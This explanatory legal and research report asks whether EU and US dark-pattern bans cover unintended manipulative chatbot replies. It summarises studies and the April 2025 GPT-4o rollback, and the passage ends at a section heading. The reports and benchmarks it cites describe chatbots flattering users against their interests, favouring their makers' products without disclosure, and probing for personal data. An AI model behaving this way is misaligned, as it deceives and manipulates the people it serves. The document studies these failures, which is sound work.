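# Whether bans on dark patterns reach manipulative chatbot replies that nobody designed

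## Dark patterns, chatbot replies and the laws in question

A dark pattern is an interface design that deceives, pressures or manipulates people into choices they would not otherwise make. Websites and apps use dark patterns to sell subscriptions, slip extras into shopping baskets and collect personal data. Consumer law in both the European Union and the United States prohibits many of them. A chatbot generates its replies with a large language model, and those replies can flatter users, favour its maker's products or draw out private details. Some companies may want this, but it can also happen without anyone at the company deciding that it should. It is then unclear whether a rule about designs applies, a question the drafters of most of these laws did not face.

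The hidden cancel button is the classic dark pattern. *Hard to cancel*, an entry in Deceptive Patterns' online catalogue of manipulative designs, describes services that are easy to join but hard to leave. The company hides the cancel option, requires a phone call or makes the procedure needlessly long, and some customers give up and keep paying. The entry's example is the *New York Times*, where one test cancellation took about eight minutes of conversation with a customer service agent.

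In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million consumers to settle a case over a design of this sort in its Prime subscription. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had alleged that Amazon enrolled millions of people without their consent and deliberately made cancelling complex to stop them from leaving. Amazon settled before any verdict, so no court decided the whole case. The FTC published remarks from company documents, including one that described leading consumers into unwanted subscriptions as "an unspoken cancer".

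A false countdown pressures shoppers to buy quickly. Deceptive Patterns' *Fake urgency* describes Hurrify, an app for merchants on the shopping platform Shopify. The app shows shoppers an animated clock and claims that the sale ends at zero, but the default option on the merchant's settings page restarts the clock when it gets there. Shopify appears to have banned the app since. The European Commission's *EU check reveals misleading sales practices online* (2026) covers 314 online traders during the Black Friday and Cyber Monday sales. Of these, 18% used pressure selling, such as countdown timers or warnings that stock was running out, and more than half of those cases were misleading.

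Harry Brignull, a British designer with a doctorate in cognitive science, proposed the name "dark patterns" for an existing practice in a blog post of 8 July 2010. Brignull (2010), in *Dark Patterns*, applied it to designs that someone had crafted with care, and with a good grasp of psychology, to trick users. He distinguished these from ordinary bad design, which he put down to "laziness, mistakes, or school-boy errors". His first list included low-cost airlines that put insurance in the basket unasked and supermarkets that sell goods in bundles of different sizes so that shoppers cannot compare prices. He left out plain scams because he was interested in the tricks of otherwise respectable companies. He founded the site darkpatterns.org in the same year, and designers and later lawmakers adopted his vocabulary (Deceptive Patterns, *Dr Harry Brignull*). The site now uses the term "deceptive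 patterns".

Brignull's dark pattern is made by a designer who knows what the screen is for. Later writers have relaxed this requirement. The law professor Dickinson (2026), in *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers*, describes designs that mislead by accident, for instance when a company tests two versions of a screen and keeps the one with more sign-ups, without noticing that it gets them by confusing people. Even then, a person drew the screen and could have looked at it before launch, but nobody drafts a chatbot's reply or has that chance to check it.

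### How a chatbot produces a reply

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run enormous amounts of text through it. At each point the model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual next token more probable. After trillions of these steps, the model can plausibly continue almost any text, although nobody wrote its sentences or manners into it.

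A model fresh from pretraining continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. They show it examples of good answers. They also have people read two replies to the same request and mark the better one. A second model learns from many thousands of these choices to predict which reply a person would prefer, and scores replies accordingly. The developers then adjust the chatbot's model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Practice varies. Other AI models now do much of the rating, often using written principles, and some training uses tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics. Each method changes the model's tendencies. Raters judge only a sample of replies, but the changed tendencies also affect replies in conversations that no rater has read.

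The system prompt comes next. It is text that the company places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight, with instructions on things like the chatbot's name, its tone, the tools it may use and the subjects it should avoid. A company that builds its chatbot on someone else's model may control little beyond this text.

The reply itself arises by sampling. The model takes in the system prompt and the conversation so far and computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

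p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

The sum runs over all tokens *j*, and *T*, the "temperature", is a setting that makes the choice more or less random. Suppose the reply so far reads "Your business plan is" and, for simplicity, only three words can follow. At *T* = 1 the model might give "promising" a probability of 50%, "ambitious" 30% and "risky" 20%. The program picks one at random with those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next word. Lowering *T* to 0.5 favors the most likely word, raising the probability of "promising" to about 66%. Each word picked also changes the probabilities of later words, so a reply that begins with "promising" will probably continue to be positive. Two people who ask the same thing on the same day can therefore get different replies, one praising the plan and the other warning against it.

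Leiser and Santos (2024), in *Dark Patterns, Enforcement, and the Emerging Digital Design Acquis*, call manipulation by systems like this "stochastic" because identical inputs can lead to different outcomes and the system changes in ways that neither users nor developers can predict. They class it among the "darkest" patterns, meaning the hardest to detect rather than the most harmful.

A chatbot's reply typically appears on the user's screen while the model is still producing it. Companies may filter replies automatically, and staff may read samples afterwards, but normally no employee writes a reply or sees it before the user does. People chose the training text, the instructions to raters, the system prompt and the temperature, but not the wording of the reply.

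### Three replies to test the law on

Our example is a company that offers a chatbot with free and paid tiers to consumers in the EU and the US. We call the company the provider, whether or not it trained the model itself.

A woman tells a chatbot that she wants to put her savings into a DVD rental shop. The rent she enters is higher than her expected sales. The chatbot calls the plan bold and well thought out, and offers to help with the next steps. When her free messages run out, she buys the paid tier to continue planning. The chatbot's reply is sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

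A man asks the chatbot which AI assistant is best. It recommends its provider's own assistant, for reasons that apply equally to several rivals, and does not say who makes it. This is a biased reply, meaning one that favours a product, company or view without saying so.

The third user only wants to chat about the rain and a dull weekend. Although nothing in the conversation calls for it, the chatbot asks what illnesses the user has had and which medicines they took. An intrusive reply is one that draws out personal data the task does not need.

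All three examples are invented, though researchers have measured similar behavior to the first two in commercial models. In each example, nobody at the provider wrote the reply, ordered it or aimed for it. The system prompt doesn't tell the chatbot to flatter, promote the provider's products or ask about health, and nobody trained the model for any of those purposes. Each is therefore an unintended reply. The second would no longer qualify if the provider had added a line to the system prompt telling the chatbot to recommend the provider's own product.

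The question is whether a ban written for designs applies to a reply that the design team did not choose. The provider did not decide that the chatbot should tell the woman her shop was a good idea, but it did decide to build the chatbot, train or configure it in a certain way and put it on the market, and it earns money from her subscription.

### The laws

Four of the five laws that matter most here come from the EU. Of those four, only Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 regulation, was written with interfaces in mind. In the text published by the Council of the European Union, providers of online platforms may not "design, organise or operate" their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores users' information and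 spreads it to the public at their request, such as a social network. Small companies are exempt unless their platform counts as very large. The ban also does not apply to practices that the EU's general consumer directive or its data protection regulation covers.

The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (UCPD), from 2005, is older than the term dark pattern. It binds every trader who deals with consumers, online or in a shop. A practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and distorts, or is likely to distort, the average consumer's decisions about a product. The two main kinds of unfair practice are misleading and aggressive ones. Each member state chooses whether courts or authorities hear the cases, and competitors may also bring them. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation, the Digital Fairness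 Act (DFA). As of December 2026 the DFA is still a proposal and the UCPD remains in force.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs what companies may do with personal data and has no specific rule on interfaces. But BVDW, the German digital industry's association, accepts in its position paper *Addressing dark patterns in a targeted manner* (2025) that a manipulative cookie banner may breach the GDPR's strict rules on consent. Regulators have been using the two older laws against dark patterns for years. Leiser and Santos reviewed around 118 decisions of data protection and consumer authorities, dating up to January 2023, and found that the authorities acted against dark patterns without using the name, mostly where the trick was visible on the screen.

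Of the five laws, only the AI Act is specifically about AI. Its Article 5 has prohibited certain manipulative systems since 2 February 2025. *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists four conditions that must all be met for the ban on harmful manipulation to apply: someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it; the system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques; the objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour; and this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Enforcement has been possible since August 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes enforcement power as highly scattered, with several authorities sharing the work even within one country.

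In the United States, the central rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. The official text, in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, declares unlawful "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". Section 5 applies to companies and persons in general, with exceptions for banks, airlines and some other businesses that answer to other regulators. The FTC can bring a complaint, hold a hearing and order a company to stop. The states have their own consumer laws, many of which follow the same model.

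| Law | Binds | Enforcer | Core prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 25 | Online platforms, except most small companies | National Digital Services Coordinators; also the European Commission for very large platforms | Interfaces that deceive, manipulate or impair free and informed decisions |
| UCPD | All traders dealing with consumers | National courts and consumer authorities | Unfair commercial practices, above all misleading and aggressive ones |
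| GDPR | Organisations that process personal data | National data protection authorities | Using personal data unfairly, without a legal ground or beyond what the purpose needs |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Those who market, put into service or use an AI system | Several authorities, chiefly national | Manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort behaviour and do, or are likely to do, significant harm |
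| Section 5 | Most businesses in the US | FTC | Unfair or deceptive acts or practices |

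## How manipulative replies arise without anyone choosing them

The three example replies test the law only if chatbots produce replies like them without being instructed to. The evidence is strongest for flattery, which researchers have measured in many models, and they can explain much of how training produces it. They have also measured bias toward a chatbot's maker, but know less about its causes. The evidence for intrusive questions consists of little more than incident reports.

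### From approval to flattery

A reward model learns from raters' choices to score a chatbot's replies. Suppose raters slightly prefer replies that agree with the user. They may do so without being told to, because agreement can seem kinder or because they share the user's mistake. The reward model then gives agreeing replies higher scores, since this helps it predict the raters' choices, and training pushes the chatbot toward agreement.

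An early statement of this account is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy in five AI assistants. Raters were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, build on that finding and work out the mathematics. (RLHF, short for reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of training.) The standard reward model turns the difference between two scores *r* into the probability that a rater prefers reply *a* to reply *b*:

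P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Training then raises the chatbot's average score, while a penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the original model. In the ideal case, the new probability of each reply is proportional to the old one times a factor that grows with its score:

p_new(reply) ∝ p_old(reply) × exp(β · r(reply))

Here β measures how hard training pushes toward high scores. Suppose the chatbot can give the woman with the DVD rental shop only two replies, one that praises her plan and one that warns her. The original model praises it 40% of the time. Raters prefer the praise in 60 of 100 comparisons, which gives it a score advantage of ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The trained model praises the plan 50% of the time at β = 1, 77% at β = 4, and more than 97% at β = 10. At β = 10, the raters' mild preference for praise has made the chatbot almost certain to praise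 the plan, though no rater or developer asked for that.

Shapira and colleagues prove that, with many possible replies, agreement with a false belief becomes more common exactly when agreeing replies have a higher average value of exp(β · r) than correcting ones. Because the exponential gives great weight to the highest scores, a few flattering replies that score extremely well can make agreement more common even if the typical correction scores better. If the original model almost never agrees with the false belief, training has little to amplify.

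Shapira and colleagues also tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. For roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When they drew several candidate replies to those questions and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose with the number of candidates. On the remaining questions, the same procedure reduced it. Training on approval therefore does not always produce sycophancy. They also derive a penalty on agreement that would in theory stop the increase, provided that developers can reliably detect agreement with a false belief.

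Two papers from the autumn of 2026 put less weight on the raters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large sets of human choices. For each set, it reports the share of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable reply minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one set, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, and ties were the most common result in all three. Some of this preference is harmless, since a chatbot should agree with a user who is right. But the difference depended heavily on who the raters were. Where users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, an open website where users vote on replies. In Community Alignment, which samples raters from five countries to study diverse values, it was −2.3, a slight preference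 for the less agreeable reply.

The same researchers, most of them at Meta, found two other routes to flattery. The first is the written criteria that developers give to AI raters. When the researchers trained a small model against criteria that stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy, it agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when the criteria played those values down. They had picked values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it. Still, a well-meaning developer could write "be supportive" into the criteria. The second route needs no training. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points, so a memory feature may be enough to make a chatbot more flattering.

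Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, go further and doubt that human comparisons are the main cause of sycophancy. They tested three small models whose developers had released the versions from each stage of training. After learning only from example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after training on comparisons. Training on comparisons raised the score in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The example answers most closely tied to sycophancy tended to be subjective and cheerful, with words like "glad" and "fun".

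This is good evidence about those three models, but it may not hold for large commercial ones. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that bigger AI models, which had already gone through preference training, wrote a sizable part of the example answers, so raters' preferences may have had an indirect influence. They conclude that developers' choice of data may deserve more of the blame than users' preferences. On either account, someone at the developer chose the texts, the raters or the criteria, but flattery could arise without anyone choosing it.

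### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best documented case of manipulation that apparently nobody chose comes from OpenAI. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated chatbot praised almost any idea, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that it supported even delusions and destructive plans.

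OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of why an update made its chatbot sycophantic. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also says that user feedback can favor more agreeable replies, and that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse.

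Unlike a hired rater's choice, a thumbs-up comes from the person the chatbot has just agreed with, and this difference may be important. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias toward agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the message also judges the replies, because people favor answers that match their own beliefs. They did not test this, but it would fit what happened at OpenAI.

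The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the launch process did not specifically test for it. OpenAI put the favorable results ahead of the testers' unease and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

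By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In a first statement on 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat behavior problems as grounds for stopping a launch, even when user trials look good.

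Two facts suggest that the flattery was unintended. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it, and the company withdrew the update within days although trial users had liked it. However, this account is OpenAI's own, and the company has a strong incentive to describe a mistake rather than a plan. OpenAI also clearly aimed for something close to flattery. It added a reward for replies that users liked, and flattery is one way to earn that reward. It then launched the update because users liked the result. Nobody had ordered the flattering replies of the last day or two either, but OpenAI had known about the problem since Sunday, so they no longer came as a surprise.

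### How often chatbots do it

One update at one company is weak evidence about chatbots in general. In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) made the first broad attempt to count dark patterns in chatbot replies. They wrote sample messages designed to provoke six kinds of behavior, had language models produce more in the same style, and reviewed the results. They put the resulting 660 prompts to 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral. Three of the tested models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each rated all 9,240 replies.

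| Category | What the judges looked for | GPT-4o as judge | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing or summarizing it | 79% | 66% | 49% |
| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship with the user | 77% | 73% | 49% |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful content | 55% | 50% | 56% |
| Anthropomorphization | Suggesting that the chatbot is a person | 35% | 40% | 18% |
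| Brand bias | Making the chatbot's maker or its products look better | 29% | 19% | 15% |
| Sycophancy | Bending the truth to reinforce the user's beliefs | 13% | 8% | 4% |
| Average | | 48% | 43% | 32% |

Kran and colleagues report an average of 48%, which matches GPT-4o's judgments. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, the average would have been a third lower. Three people also labeled 1,680 of the replies. They agreed closely with the AI judges on harmful content but much less on brand bias, and the Gemini judge was more lenient than the other two about brand bias in Gemini models. The table is therefore better for comparing categories than for estimating how often chatbots manipulate people, especially since the prompts were meant to provoke the behavior.

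The low figure for sycophancy also depends on the prompts. Many invite the model to endorse a conspiracy theory or pseudoscience, such as the claim that the Earth is flat, and most models refuse. Everyday flattery is far more common. Yang and colleagues used a test of personal advice that counted validating the user, avoiding direct guidance and accepting the user's premise as sycophancy. The finished models scored between 74% and 87% on it.

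To test for biased replies, DarkBench includes a prompt about the best chatbot model available today, which is close to the example of the man who asks for the best AI assistant. Meta's Llama 3 70B wrote that it would highlight one of the most popular models and then described Llama. As rated by GPT-4o, GPT-4 showed brand bias in 64% of its replies to such prompts and Mistral 7B in 1%. Kran and colleagues write that some models are "explicitly designed" to favor their developers' products, but they examined only the models' replies, which cannot show what anyone at the companies decided. They also found that models from the same company behave alike. This could reflect company policy, but shared training data would have the same result. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, likewise name both biased training data and commercial tuning as possible causes of brand favoritism.

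Kran and colleagues also compared their categories with Brignull's list of 16 interface patterns. By their reckoning, replies can fully reproduce four of them: disguised ads, nagging, sneaking and trick wording. For example, an unlabeled recommendation of the maker's own product works as a disguised ad. Three more have partial counterparts. Biased rankings, for instance, resemble comparison prevention. The other nine, including the hidden cancel button and the false countdown, have no counterpart because they depend on buttons, prices and billing. Harmful generation, one of the six DarkBench categories, has no equivalent on Brignull's list. None of the six covers questions that draw out personal data, so DarkBench has no figure for intrusive replies.

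All 14 models are out of date, but Liu, Jing and colleagues (*DarkBench+*, 2026) extended the test to nearly 40 models, several languages and the reasoning that newer models display before they answer, where they found significant risks of manipulation. In a broader comparison of sycophancy, Conlon and Schwardmann (*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no trend toward more sycophancy over time.

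Most of these tests query the model directly, without the hidden system prompt and other features of the product people use, so the rates they measure are weak evidence of what a given company's customers saw. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes an audit that used both the developer interface and the ordinary chat window, which researchers almost never use for testing, to hold 56 long conversations with two versions of ChatGPT. Direct tests can still help explain why a model favors its maker. If it does so without a system prompt, the cause must be its training.

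### What users notice and whom they blame

Shi and colleagues sorted 482 reported incidents with chatbots into 11 types of manipulation. Then, for each type, they showed 34 regular chatbot users aged 19 to 29 two replies to the same message, one manipulative and one neutral. The participants did not know that one reply in each pair was manipulative, and the interviewers asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative.

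Brand favoritism was noticed by 31 of the 34 participants. In that scenario, a user asks which color of light helps with sleep, and the chatbot adds a list of lamps with prices. A reply that leaves out a rival's product would probably be harder to notice. Only 17 noticed excessive flattery, and some participants took the praise for ordinary politeness. In one scenario the chatbot congratulates a user who has stopped taking their medication, and one participant found this "heart-warming" until they compared it with the neutral reply.

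The study also describes incidents of intrusive replies, in which assistants suddenly asked whether they could put a question to the user and then probed about names, relationships or mental health. Shi and colleagues turned this into a scenario, and several participants felt that the chatbot was prying, while one thought it made the conversation more fun. The incidents show that such questions occur, but not how often, or whether a company wanted them. Personal questions keep people talking and yield data, so it is at least as plausible that a company intended them as that they arose by accident.

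People usually blame the company for a deceptive website, but study participants were less sure whom to blame for a chatbot's replies. When the chatbot posed as a licensed counselor, 22 participants held the company responsible, eight the model and two the user. When it gave made-up references, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. Six blamed the user for falling for flattery. Of another case, one participant said, "I don't know who to blame - it just feels wrong." These answers suggest that many users do not see a company's decision behind a chatbot's reply, though they do not settle whose act the reply is in law.

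### What flattery does to decisions

A flattering reply may annoy people without changing what they do. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this with 1,500 participants and 30 decision tasks, including investing, forecasting stock prices and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to a chatbot and others did not, and all made a final choice.

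The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, although most experts in a survey expected it to drive them further apart. In tasks with a correct answer, people did slightly better with the chatbot than without it. Conlon and Schwardmann think users learned something from the facts and objections the chatbot still mentioned, and allowed for its flattery.

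A third group talked to a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to be more sycophantic. They benefited less and ended up about as far apart as participants who had no chatbot. On average, then, sycophantic advice did no harm compared with no advice, but more sycophantic advice was worse than less sycophantic advice. Some people can still fare badly when the average over 30 tasks shows no harm, and people who seldom use AI benefited less. The woman with the DVD rental shop may be one of them.

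Other experiments found harm in narrower settings. Conlon and Schwardmann cite work by Cheng and colleagues (2025), in which people who had discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot were less willing to make up than those who had talked to one built to resist flattery. In that experiment, too, the researchers had made the chatbot flatter people deliberately. Experiments like these show what sycophantic replies can do to people, but not where such replies come from in a commercial product.

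Conlon and Schwardmann found evidence against a deliberate plan. Their participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and were somewhat less keen to use it again. Existing models are also much less sycophantic than that version, although any company could make them more so with a few lines of text. The participants' reaction is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's trial, in which users seemed to like the flattering update. Perhaps people enjoy flattery up to a point, and the update had not reached that point during the short trial.

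### Whether these replies are dark patterns at all

Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" for tricks that someone had carefully crafted. A well-known definition by Luguri and Strahilevitz covers interfaces whose designers "knowingly confuse users". Critics object that if the term also covers replies nobody planned, it no longer distinguishes dark patterns from plain error. DarkBench gives this objection some support. A model that writes an essay in favor of starvation diets because the user asked for one has done something harmful, but it has not tricked that user. Much the same is true of warm replies to a lonely person who asks for a friend, which the benchmark can count as user retention.

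Shi and colleagues argue that outsiders often cannot tell whether a manipulative reply was planned. Training data, tuning and deployment all shape the reply, and no single designer writes it. They therefore define dark patterns in language models by their influence on users, "whether intentional or emergent". Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) take the same approach in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group in Washington. From earlier research on interfaces, they compiled 37 patterns that could occur in chatbots. These fall into five groups: exploiting data and memory, misleading information, prolonging use, false emotional connection and pressure to pay. The list mainly describes what could happen, with examples, and does not show how often each pattern occurs.

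Joshi and colleagues accept that such patterns may emerge from a model's behavior without any intent to deceive. But they point out that platforms differ in which patterns they show, and infer that the patterns often result from design choices. This is a better reply than the appeal to influence alone because it keeps a link to design. A company picks the reward signals and decides to launch, and another company might have chosen differently. The argument works well for sycophantic and biased replies, which push users toward a belief or a product much as a misleading screen would. It does not work for categories such as harmful generation, where the user gets what they asked for.

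It also doesn't follow that the law must use the word the same way. Joshi and colleagues say their usage is broader than the legal one, which they read as centering on unfair or deceptive practices that get people to hand over money, data or something else of value.

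## Intent and effect in the definition of a dark pattern

Brignull reserved the term "dark pattern" for tricks that someone had crafted, while Shi and colleagues judge a reply by its influence on users. Legal definitions differ in the same way. Under an intent test, a design is a dark pattern if the company aimed to mislead or pressure people. Under an effect test, it is enough that the design misleads or pressures them, or is likely to. A pure intent test cannot cover an unintended reply, so whether a ban applies to such replies depends largely on which test the law uses.

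### Five states of mind

Criminal lawyers have long found the word "intent" too imprecise. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for US states, distinguishes purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. The table adapts these levels of fault to chatbots and adds a level for no fault. In every row, the chatbot praises the woman's plan for a DVD rental shop.

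| State of mind | What happened at the provider |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The provider trains the chatbot to praise business plans because flattered users buy subscriptions. |
| Knowledge that the effect will follow | The provider only wants better user ratings. Its tests show that the new version praises hopeless plans, and it launches that version anyway. |
| Awareness of a risk | Staff know that training on user ratings can produce flattery. They launch without finding out whether it has. |
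| Failure to check | Nobody thinks of flattery, although published tests exist and a careful company would have run one. |
| No fault | The chatbot passes good tests. It flatters only after weeks of conversation, in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed. |

In every case but purpose, the provider could truthfully say that no designer intended the flattery. That is a good excuse if the company had tested carefully, but a poor one if it knew what would happen. The law can set the threshold for liability at any of these points. A rule that requires purpose reaches only the top row, a negligence rule extends to companies that failed to check, and strict liability covers even a company that was not at fault.

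A company's state of mind can also change while the chatbot stays the same. According to OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update, staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but none of the launch tests measured it. OpenAI's state of mind at launch was therefore somewhere between awareness of a risk and failure to check for it. Once OpenAI recognized the problem, it knew the chatbot would keep flattering people until the rollback was complete.

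### The definitions compared

Design researchers first defined dark patterns by intent. *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design* (2018), by Colin Gray and colleagues, described designers who use their knowledge of human behavior against users. In *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), Arunesh Mathur and colleagues searched about 11,000 shopping websites for dark patterns, which they defined by their effect on people. Their search could find a countdown clock but not the designer's motives. On 140 of the sites, as Dickinson recounts, the offer was still valid after the clock ran out, which suggests an intent to mislead. But the search also found 22 outside firms that sold ready-made dark patterns, so a shop could have one without designing it.

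Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar reviewed the literature in *What Makes a Dark Pattern... Dark?* (2021) and found a set of related concerns rather than one consistent definition. Some definitions mentioned the designer's role, while others covered only the interface and its consequences.

Public bodies have mostly defined dark patterns by effect rather than intent. The FTC's staff did so in *Bringing Dark Patterns to Light* (2022), as did the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, in *Dark Commercial Patterns* (2022). California's voters had already approved an effect-based definition in November 2020 as part of a privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act. The regulations that the California Privacy Protection Agency (2026) now applies under that law give intent a minor role. The EU's fullest description of dark patterns is in *Recital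 67* of the DSA, part of the explanatory preamble.

| Definition | Operative words | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Brignull | "carefully crafted to trick users" | Intent |
| Gray and colleagues, 2018 | "designers use their knowledge of human behavior" to build deceptive functions | Intent |
| Mathur and colleagues, 2019 | "coercing, steering, or deceiving users into making unintended and potentially harmful decisions" | Effect |
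| Mathur and colleagues, 2021 | "a set of thematically related considerations" | Both, in different definitions they reviewed |
| California statute, 2020 | "designed or manipulated with the substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy" | Effect |
| FTC staff, 2022 | "trick or manipulate users into making choices they would not otherwise have made" | Effect |
| OECD, 2022 | "subvert or impair consumer autonomy, decision-making or choice" | Effect |
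| DSA, recital 67 | "either on purpose or in effect" | Both; either is enough |
| BVDW, 2025 | "only when a design specifically aims to induce users" to act against their informed wishes | Intent |
| California regulations, 2026 version | Intent is "not determinative" but "a factor to be considered" | Effect, with intent as a factor |

In ordinary English, "trick" and "manipulate" suggest a purpose, so the FTC staff's wording is less purely a test of effect than the OECD's. Recital 67 describes practices that "materially distort or impair" people's ability to choose freely, on purpose or in effect. This could include a failed attempt to manipulate, or it could require actual distortion in every case. On either reading, an unintended distortion is enough. But a recital only guides the interpretation of a law and cannot create a prohibition by itself.

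The German industry association BVDW rejects this approach and calls the intention to manipulate "crucial". It argues that all advertising influences people, so a definition based on influence cannot separate a dark pattern from ordinary marketing. Someone who shops while hungry may buy too much, but the shop has not abused anyone. This is a fair objection to a test that counts any influence, but most of the effect tests in the table are narrower and require, for example, that a design deceives people or substantially impairs their choice. The association also weakens its position by adding that a design's practical implementation matters, not only its claimed purpose.

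### California's changing rule on intent

California's regulators have changed their position more than once on how much intent should matter. Savage (2025), in *"Dark Patterns" Make Their Appearance in California's New Privacy Law*, traces the statute's wording partly to the DETOUR Act, a federal bill that Congress never passed. That bill covered interfaces with "the purpose or substantial effect" of impairing users' choices, but California's statute kept only the part about effect.

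The California Privacy Protection Agency's first draft of the regulations, in 2022, disregarded intent. A revised draft that November made it "a factor to be considered". Justin Brookman of the consumer organization Consumer Reports objected in *Comments of Consumer Reports In Response to the California Privacy Protection Agency* (2022) that intent is hard to prove and has no bearing on whether a design deceives people. In his view, it belongs in decisions about whether to sue and how much to demand. The agency kept the new wording, explaining in its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2023) that the statute does not require intent and that the rule had to make clear how intent counts when the agency assesses violations.

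Prighter's *Requirements for Methods for Submitting CCPA Requests and Obtaining Consumer Consent* reproduces an older version of the rule. Under that version, if a company did not intend its interface to impair choice but knew that it did and left it alone, the interface "may still be" a dark pattern. Deliberate ignorance of the effect could also count against the company. Since January 2026, such an interface "is still a dark pattern", and the sentence on deliberate ignorance has been removed. Companies may not benefit from avoiding checks, though, because the new version requires them to test their methods of obtaining consent, which the old one only recommended.

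The answer is now clear for purpose and knowledge, but less clear for a company that never noticed the effect. The rule opens by calling any interface with the required effect a dark pattern, which should include effects the company missed. But that reading seems to make the later sentence about companies that know of the effect unnecessary, so a company could argue that unnoticed effects don't count. It could add that the agency, when explaining a neighboring example about broken links, denied that the example created strict liability. However, the statute does not require knowledge, and the agency's enforcement staff also take the broad view. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Avoiding Dark Patterns* (2024), an advisory without legal force, states that "Dark patterns are about effect, not intent." It also covers interfaces that a company gets from a supplier, which would matter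 to a provider that runs its chatbot on another company's model.

This test is broad, but California uses it only to decide whether people have validly agreed to the use of their data. The main consequence of a dark pattern is that the agreement doesn't count. It makes sense for the definition to put effect ahead of intent, because a person confused by a screen hasn't agreed to anything, whatever its designer wanted. The definition doesn't help the woman with the DVD rental shop. It would come much closer to covering a chatbot that talked someone into allowing wider use of their medical details.

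### Why regulators moved toward effect

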